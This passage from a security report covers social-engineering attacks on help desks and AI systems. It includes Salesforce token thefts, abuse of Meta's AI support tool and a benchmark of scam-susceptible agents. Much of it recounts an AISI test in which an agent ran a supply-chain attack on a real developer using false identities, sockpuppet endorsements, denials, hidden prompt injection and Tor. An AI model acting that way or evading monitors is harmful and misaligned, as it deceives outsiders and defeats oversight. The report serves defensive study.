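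Companies also need strict account recovery. Talos recommends that the help desk verify employees before they can register a new login method, and a speaker on the podcast Talos Takes says employees should have to talk to a person at the IT desk. That would stop an attacker who has only a stolen password from registering a phone unnoticed. But the attackers at MGM and TfL exploited this kind of conversation. Kutscher says in Briefly's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in* that a help desk "by default, tries to help". The conversation adds security only if the help-desk agent must apply a firm test and cannot waive it.

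The strictest identity check requires staff to appear in person. After the attack on TfL, all of its roughly 28,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Two Scattered Spider hackers plead guilty over Transport for London cyberattack* (2026). If each visit took an hour, the total was 28,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Routine in-person checks would affect only the few people locked out on a given day, but some would be affected much more than others. Someone at head office might lose ten minutes, while someone who works at home, far from any office, might lose a day, and a night worker might find nobody there to check a passport.

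These burdens matter for security because people make exceptions to a rule they find unbearable, and an attacker needs only one exception. A company can reduce the burdens by giving each employee a spare key in advance, letting any branch check identity, and offering limited access while the employee waits. Keeping recovery strict for everyone and limiting what each account can reach is safer than using weaker recovery for junior staff, since the attackers in the Talos cases were content to target anyone.

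Compared with these measures, training staff to recognise a fake voice looks like a poor main defence. Listeners in the experiment described earlier could not tell AI callers from human ones, and the attackers at MGM and TfL seem to have needed only real voices. SecurityBrief UK notes that help-desk staff can give in to an urgent request even after training. Training is more useful for teaching staff to report odd calls at once, even if they have already said too much. In the example of 40 calls, one early report reduced the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, even though many of the remaining employees could still be fooled. Employees will report quickly only if they don't expect to be punished for having answered.

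## Attacks on the systems around an AI assistant

In two large thefts of 2025, a single permission already covered the data the attackers wanted, so they didn't have to work their way from an ordinary account to more important systems. Both campaigns took records from Salesforce, an online service where companies keep details of their customers, sales and support requests. Companies often connect other programs to it, including AI assistants, and each connected program holds an access token for the records.

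### An application approved over the phone

In the first campaign, callers posed as IT support and talked employees into connecting a program to their company's Salesforce account. *The Cost of a Call* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 4 June 2025) describes several months of these calls, often to English-speaking branches of multinational companies. The program was often an altered version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving records in bulk. Employees connected it during the call by entering a code on Salesforce's page for connecting applications. In some cases the attackers had named the program "My Ticket Portal" to match their story.

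The program could then search and copy the company's data, and the attackers started copying immediately. In every case Google saw, they deceived users and exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself. They also used login details that employees had typed into fake pages or given away on the phone to get into victims' accounts on other services, such as Okta and Microsoft 365. Some victims received a demand for bitcoin only months later, possibly because a second group handled the extortion.

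Particle's *Voice phishing campaign uses fake Salesforce Data Loader*, a news summary, puts the number of targets at about 20 companies in Europe and the Americas, only some of which lost data. Google's report does not give the number of victims, but Google later added that it had been one of them, in June. The attackers copied mostly public information, consisting of contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses, before Google cut off their access. Another victim noticed the copying and cut off access when the attackers had taken about 10% of the data.

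Multi-factor authentication is a weak defence here, because the employee can complete the login and then approve the wrong program. The callers also asked employees for their authentication codes. Google recommends letting only a few trusted administrators connect new applications, and strictly limiting who can export data in bulk. Under those rules, an ordinary employee could not have approved the program, even if they fully believed the caller.

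### Tokens held by a chat assistant

The second campaign began at Salesloft, a sales software company that supplies Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account, where it stores code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software. Salesloft's summary of Mandiant's investigation does not explain how the intruder first got in, so deception of an employee can't be ruled out.

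From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The attacker did not need their employees to answer a call or approve anything new, because the organisations had already given Drift access.

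The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and learning how the support system worked. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs.

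Customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into a support request. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. A break-in at the supplier of Drift, a website chat assistant, had therefore put Cloudflare's customers at risk, even if they had never heard of the product.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. On 23 August, six days after the theft, Cloudflare learned it was a victim. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft could revoke the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

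Salesloft responded by taking Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, whose users temporarily lost its deal and forecasting functions. Mandiant found no sign of the attacker in that product beyond limited reconnaissance.

| | Call campaign | Drift campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Several months before June 2025, and continuing that month | Data theft from 8 to 18 August 2025, after access to Salesloft's code from March |
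| Organisations | About 20 targeted | More than 700 potentially affected |
| Permission used | An employee's approval of a new application | Tokens from earlier approvals of Drift |
| Data taken | Customer records, and data from other cloud accounts | Customer records and support cases, including keys and passwords |
| How access ended | Victims detected it and cut it off | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens centrally, and some customers had to cancel their own keys |

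Neither campaign is evidence that an AI deceived anyone. Google describes the callers as the group's operators and does not mention AI, and the published account of the Drift theft contains no deceptive conversation. Drift's ability to chat was irrelevant because the attacker only wanted the tokens it held. The two victim counts measure different things, but it makes sense that the Drift count is much larger. Callers have to deceive someone at each company, while one break-in at a supplier can expose all its customers.

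Making access tokens expire sooner would not have been enough to stop the Drift attacker, who also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the final theft, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a 65% chance of falling between them. An attacker who expected weekly replacement could have copied the data on the first day, and one still inside Drift's systems could have stolen the new secrets.

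Restricting where a token works would probably have helped more. Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of network addresses, and the attacker connected from others. A customer that accepted connections only from Drift's addresses could have refused the attacker's, even though the token was valid.

### Login details for a coding assistant

Attackers also look for stored credentials on employees' own computers, as in the search of a Mac for Claude Code login details mentioned earlier. Help Net Security reports no sign that the attacker used those details, so the case doesn't show what the attacker could have done with them.

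In another case from the third quarter of 2026, someone got a job using false credentials and installed Claude Code and GitHub's coding assistant. Investigators found no evidence of theft or other malicious activity, but the employee could copy code repositories and connect to databases, and could have used the assistants to automate an attack on both. Because the deception took place during hiring, the employee had legitimate access that a help desk would not have questioned.

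Some thefts of AI credentials may not target AI accounts specifically, because general-purpose malware collects whatever credentials it finds. Cisco Talos reports that Anthropic warned Claude users in September 2026 about malware that steals login details, and stressed that it was general-purpose.

The reliability of a finding that nobody used a stolen credential depends on the logs. Insufficient logging was the most common weakness in Talos's cases that quarter, appearing in more than 40% of them. Talos recommends keeping at least 90 days of logs off the device that produced them, because attackers delete local logs.

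### A support assistant that could reset passwords

Some companies now use AI agents for help desk work. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted tool Meta had built for locked-out users. They connected from near each account's usual location and asked the assistant to link the account to their own email address, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). They then received a password reset link. The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force.

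Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the count for that state an upper bound because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. The total is presumably an upper bound too. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a higher figure of about 34,000 users from The New York Times, which includes people whose usernames changed or who temporarily lost control of their profiles.

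Meta says that the AI tool worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code, which should have compared the email address in the request with the one on file. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a description of the incident as a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker gets a more privileged program to use its privileges on their behalf. The two explanations are compatible, because the assistant could start a password reset that a stranger could not, and the code that should have blocked the reset failed.

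This is a confirmed case of an AI support system giving strangers control of other people's accounts, but it is weak evidence that the attackers persuaded a language model, because by Meta's explanation they didn't need to be convincing. A human agent using the same faulty software might have sent the same reset links, though one handling thousands of them might have noticed a pattern.

Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. The Decoder reports that they bypassed this protection entirely, and IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) notes that researchers disagreed. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required owners of affected accounts to prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before restoring the tool.

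The Decoder argues that a password reset should always need confirmation through the original email address or a device the company has already verified. This would have stopped the attack. It would also lock out a genuine user who has lost access to both, so the company would need a separate and equally strict procedure for them. Some victims said they couldn't reach a human through the normal support channels, which made the automated system's mistakes harder to correct.

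Support assistants can do more than reset passwords. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. One test involved a feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. He used it to send someone else what was in effect a phishing message from the company's own address. Heaton concludes that each action a chatbot can take needs its own check.

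### AI agents under sustained pressure

If no outside check stops a harmful action, only the agent's own judgement can prevent it. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement in 320 simulated attacks, half in Chinese and half in English. In each, an agent managed a user's affairs through simulated applications for payments, shopping, travel, work and other parts of daily life. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, posing as someone the user might trust. It could only send messages from outside and adapt them to the agent's replies.

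People designed the attacks with advice from anti-fraud specialists, spending about an hour on each. A typical plan began with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and built up to a larger one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed an action that lost money or revealed sensitive information. The target is more realistic than in the simulations described earlier because the intended victim is a language model.

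The attacker succeeded at least some of the time against each of the 11 models tested. The table gives results for the 160 Chinese attacks, including some for models with an added defence.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Average loss per attack | Suspicious claims checked | Actions claimed but not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% | 64 |
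| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | ¥0 | 15.8% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 17.9% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | ¥864 | 14.2% | 212 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | ¥1,932 | 15.3% | 187 |
| GLM-5 with safety instructions | 36.9% | ¥722 | 31.8% | 221 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | ¥562 | 24.7% | 37 |

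The success rate alone is a poor guide to business impact. Attacks succeeded almost equally often against Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, but Kimi lost about six times as much money. The largest loss in a single conversation exceeded ¥40,000. Agents tended to judge each payment separately, so they did not check a payment more carefully after making a small one. A limit on total payments to the same person would address this without relying on the model.

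Success rates also depended on the language. In English they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%, excluding GPT-6, which was tested only in Chinese. Attacks set in the workplace succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. A company that operates in several languages should therefore test its agents in each.

Attacks succeeded much more often at the third of four difficulty levels, where the agent could no longer contact anyone to check a claim. He et al. conclude that access to such checks is the main defence. But the attacker also knew much more about the user at that level, including medical and payment history, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. On average, the agents checked only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. At the fourth level, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the attacker's story, which sometimes made the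 agent more confident. This resembles Ashraf's prediction about attackers who answer the verification call themselves.

The last column of the table shows that agents often claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using any tool to do it. A reviewer who read only the conversation might think the agent had handled the attack well, so testers should compare the agent's statements with the log of what it did.

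### Defences inside and outside the model

Written safety instructions reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 29 of 160 (18%) to one. But even with the instructions, 45% of attacks succeeded when the attacker's messages also contained prompt injection, in the form of direct commands to ignore the safety rules. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of genuine requests without the safety instructions and 55% with them. A company might decide that such an agent is too unhelpful to use.

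The same approach reduced successful attacks on GLM-5 by about two fifths, but the agent made more false claims about its actions. He and his colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to talk about safety instead of practising it. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, because the share of claims it actually checked also doubled.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, against an attacker that kept inventing new schemes based on what had worked before. They rewarded the model at each step for checking a claim and penalized it for a dangerous action, and also rewarded or penalized it for the final outcome. This more than halved the success rate of attacks, to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of genuine requests. Training and testing took place in the same simulated environment, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

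A company can instead enforce permissions outside the model. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested agents, running on a small model, that prepared briefings while receiving misleading reports from other agents. Some of the reports included false claims of approval. The agents preparing the briefings kept requesting unapproved actions, but a separate program checked each request against the real permissions and blocked every unapproved one.

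The design almost guarantees that result, provided the program works correctly, because the program didn't rely on anything the agents told it. Meta's system was also supposed to check the email address outside the AI tool, and that check's failure exposed more than 20,000 accounts. Companies need to test these checks as thoroughly as they test the model.

### What to map before an engagement

Before a tester calls anyone, the client and the tester can list what each account, application and agent is able to do. For the imaginary freight company, part of the list might look like this:

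| Access | What it could reach | How long it lasts and who can end it | What should need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's right to connect applications | Every customer record the employee can open | Until an administrator withdraws it | Every new application |
| Website chat assistant | New enquiries, and perhaps old support cases | For the life of its refresh token, unless the company or supplier revokes it | Bulk exports and wider permissions |
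| Developer's coding assistant | The code and databases connected to it | Until the stored login expires or an administrator cancels it | Changes to software that customers use |
| AI support agent | Customer accounts | Until the company switches it off | New contact or payment details that the customer can't confirm through the old ones |

The second column should describe what a permission allows, which may be more than the program needs. A website chat assistant may need to create a record for a new visitor, but it probably doesn't need to copy every support case. The client should also check what employees and customers have typed into the records the program can read. Cloudflare's customers, for example, put keys in support requests even though the company never asked them to.

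For each token, the client should record whether it can be renewed, which network addresses may use it, and who can revoke it at any hour. If only the supplier can revoke it, the client needs to know how quickly the supplier would do that and tell its customers. A red-team engagement can test this without deceiving anyone, by declaring a particular token stolen and timing how long staff take to disable it.

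Requiring human approval isn't enough by itself. In the call campaign, a human approved the application while listening to the attacker. The approver should be someone outside the conversation, and should see who made the application and what data it could read. The name on the screen is poor evidence because the attackers chose it. When an AI agent asks for approval, the approver should see the system's own record of the proposed action, since the agent may report checks it never made. Companies also have to choose carefully which actions need approval, because people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will stop reading them.

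The list can also make a simulated call less intrusive. If the tester persuades an employee to approve a harmless application that can't read any records, the client's permission settings already show what a malicious one could have copied, so the tester can explain the business impact without opening any customer files. Calling the client's staff would reveal nothing about an attack like the Drift theft, because the weakness is in a permission they granted long ago and a supplier they don't control.

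## The UK test in which an AI agent deceived real people

In the July 2026 hacking test at AISI, a UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models, an agent chose to target software developers who had no connection with the test. In the attacks described earlier, people chose the targets, even when software generated the messages or speech.

### What AISI was measuring

AISI set out to test how well current models can break into a company's network, not whether they can deceive people. For tests of network intrusion, it builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. From 25 to 28 July, it compared an existing range with a new one by running seven models on both, with 122 runs in total. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems.

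AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly because a human attacker would have it and partly so the agents could download tools. The agents could therefore reach outsiders without breaking out of their virtual machines, and AISI found no attempt to break out. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to find out what the models could do without them. Both choices were common in such tests, but the public cannot get the models in that configuration.

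### From a coincidence to a false identity

In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, searched the internet for anything related to the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the name of a public software project matched a word in the range's theme. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the agent's own test machine. The agent decided that if it slipped malicious code into software that one of the developers maintained, a computer inside the range would install the next update and come under its control. Its reasoning was wrong at every step, and neither developer had any connection to AISI.

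Tampering with software that other people will install is called a supply-chain attack. If this one had worked, the victims would have been the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the finished program, none of whom were part of the test.

The agent then followed much the same stages as the imaginary attacker at the freight company. It researched both developers and worked out when its target was likely to be online. Under a false identity, it sent the project a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the maintainer can accept or refuse. The change fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden program for installing malware.

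A bystander, 24-year-old University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview with him. The agent denied it and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then replaced that part with a different version and rewrote the history of the change so that the original no longer appeared. It used three versions in all, replacing each one after somebody objected to it.

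The agent also created a second account, which it used to join the discussion as a user of the software. From that account, it said it had reviewed the code and urged the maintainer to accept the change. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent check. According to The Record, which cites AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent timed such endorsements to look like the opinions of separate people.

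Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and examined it with Claude's help, which confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons. The agent had spent 34 hours on the attempt.

Demir's doubts are the most informative detail in the case about how persuasive the agent was. They come from one person's recollection, but they suggest that a few confident messages from two invented people can unsettle someone with technical knowledge who has already seen the evidence. Testing the code helped him, but more argument in the thread would not have helped much, since the agent could always reply.

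### Messages to developers and to their AI assistants

Besides using the public discussion, the agent sent the developers five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious code, and the other three were attempts to persuade a developer to accept the change. SC Media reports that some of the malicious files were meant to capture GitHub login details so that the agent could approve the change itself. AISI had not previously seen an agent direct social engineering at real people.

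On another of the maintainer's projects, the agent posted a message with a hidden prompt injection meant for AI coding assistants. Demir also found this while investigating the pull request. The agent was thus trying to deceive both a person and any software he might use to read his messages.

In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login for its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use it, and later left them written instructions for working together, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services, getting past four checks designed to block bots, and put attack tools meant for the range on the public internet. The attack failed because of a technical error. Mythos 5 agents exposed attack tools in a similar way in four runs. Exposing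 the tools put outsiders at some risk but did not involve a conversation with anyone.

### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. They declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

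The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic. AISI had no system for checking the agents' actions in real time, so the campaign might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers. It told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. By the time of iTnews's report, it had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

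### Nine runs in 43 and one in 35

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
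| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5's share is about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference that looks too large to be luck. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and every run were independent, the chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having at most one of the ten affected runs would be less than 2%.

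However, the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub. One agent's decision could therefore add several runs to the count. If, for illustration, four of the nine Mythos 5 agents went outside the test only because they found such material, excluding them would leave Mythos 5 with five affected runs, or 12%. A split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

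The two models may not have faced the same conditions either. The Hacker News points out that AISI did not present its figures as a comparison or establish that the conditions matched. The instructions in some runs also contained a fault, described below, and a model that received the faulty version more often would look worse for that reason alone.

The figure of 9 in 43 includes runs in which an agent only exposed its tools, so it isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 deceives people. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent, the one that pursued the maintainer. One run in 43 is about 2%, but a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 12%, even before allowing for the links between runs. The test is good evidence that an agent can deceive people without being told to, but it doesn't measure how often a company's own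 agents would do so with their filters on and a different task.

### A hard task on an open network

According to AISI, the agent deceived people because it was trying to complete its task and kept looking for ways to do so. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, compares such behaviour to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person did not expect, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

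This explains where the agent directed its efforts but not why it went so far. It may have done so partly because the task was very hard, and AISI had sometimes accidentally made it harder. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. But the mistake can't be the only cause, because some agents went outside the test even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

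The lack of live monitoring helps explain how the agent could keep going for 34 hours, though not why it began. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI had also not forbidden social engineering or told the agents what not to do on the internet. It had not been clear that models trained to respect people's intentions needed such instructions. A human tester would hardly need to be told that a stranger's hobby project is off limits. Whether a written ban would have stopped the agent depends partly on what the agent believed about the people it was deceiving.

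### Did the agent think the people were real?

The agent's reasoning gives conflicting evidence about whether it knew it was deceiving real people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent at first ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. It eventually concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that the consequences were real, and continued the attack. But it also appears to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise, calling them "personas".

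AISI investigated this by replaying the incident. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took such a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as part of the simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was an uninvolved human and that the internet was real. The models continued from the edited summary, and a simulator produced every response to their actions, so the replays could not affect real people.

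The researchers also asked the models direct questions about the situation. With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out, so the model did not necessarily send malicious code in every replay.

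This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that his project contained a file of notes for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers' projects do. Another was that no responsible designer would let an agent attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be fictional. That argument is circular because it assumes the designers intended the attack. The researchers found no bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared.

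If the model had just been bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have pointed the other way. The researchers also note that less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. They suggest, more tentatively, that training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, whether or not those conclusions were true, but AISI did not have the training details it needed to check this.

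A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that the models often didn't think about harm. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about it appeared in 11% to 57% of the attacking replays. A direct question makes a model consider the maintainer, but during a long technical task it may treat him as one more obstacle. This matters for prevention because a reminder might work on an agent that doesn't think about outsiders, while an agent that argues its way around the evidence might also dismiss the reminder.

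When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, on top of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. An explicit ban would probably have prevented most such attacks. With so few replays, though, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and an operator who runs hundreds of agents would still see some failures. The researchers note that such a ban would normally appear in a model's original instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

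When models did stop, they typically did not undo what the agent had already done to the maintainer before the replay began. A human tester who realised that a target was out of bounds would be expected to withdraw the malicious code and warn the person. If an agent only stops, someone else has to do both.

Most of the evidence about the agent's beliefs is text that the model itself produced, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The replays were also simulations, and models sometimes noticed this. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of the main replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. These uncertainties don't change the effect on the maintainer, who received the same false messages whatever the agent believed about him.

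### Other models and other tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
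|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60% for Mythos 5 is far above anything in the July test, presumably partly because every simulated run started at the point where an agent was stuck. The last column may be a better guide to future behaviour than the middle one. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these challenges, but it sometimes developed and tested an attack and stopped there mainly for practical reasons, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead.

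Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

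Tests by other organisations have also reached outsiders. OpenAI reports that models in one of its evaluations exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to get onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A false belief that the targets weren't real is easier to understand in those evaluations than in AISI's, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

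### Replies and criticism

Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that OpenAI also published its own account.

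Anthropic responded more fully on 23 October, the same day as AISI's investigation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the transcript from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. This is good evidence that the behaviour was not a fluke once the agent had reached that point. The replays don't measure how often an agent would get there, so neither the 83% nor the 9 in 43 is a general rate.

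Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. That fairly describes the hour after the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A student and a maintainer who did not work for AISI kept the malicious code out of the project.

Obsolete criticised AISI for running agents with internet access and hacking ability four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, still without adequate live monitoring or network controls. AISI largely conceded the point when it admitted that it had been slow to revisit the risk. Obsolete also called AISI's 35-page technical report admirably thorough and preferred it to OpenAI's. Schneier called AISI a good group that was trying to think these problems through.

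Some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' models were, according to Out-Law, but there is good evidence against this. GitHub confirmed the violations, and Demir, who had no part in the test, gave Reuters his own account of the argument. Suspicion is more reasonable about how the events were interpreted, because AISI investigated its own failure and Anthropic investigated its own model. The two also worked closely together on their October studies and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigators would be.

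A review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, could help with that. AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR on a review, and in October Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it would need. METR had not published any findings by then.

### What held, and what AISI changed

Human caution stopped the attack. The maintainer did not accept the code merely because it fixed a bug and a second person praised it, and Demir did not open a suspicious program on his ordinary computer. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. A busier maintainer, or one without someone like Demir, might have accepted the change. The use of a second account is also a warning for companies. An endorsement is worth something only if the maintainer already knows the reviewer,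 for much the same reason that a second approver at a help desk has to contact the employee separately.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, it had made enough changes by 1 October to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

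AISI has tightened network controls in its cyber tests, where staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Its other evaluations already used detailed controls. Anthropic confirms that deliberate internet access is no longer standard in the cyber tests. AISI has also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions. Finally, test designers must now assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do if it did, and check that the intended solution works. None of these measures relies on the agent obeying an instruction, which is sensible because Mythos 5 ignored one in three replays.

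Live monitoring could still miss misconduct by an agent that explains its actions convincingly. Anthropic's monitoring system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its behaviour look acceptable. A monitor at AISI could make the same error if it accepted an agent's description of the maintainer as a "persona". Monitoring would work better if it looked for actions that need no interpretation, such as an agent opening an account under an invented name or sending a file to an address outside the test.

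## What simulated attacks teach employees, and the harm they can do

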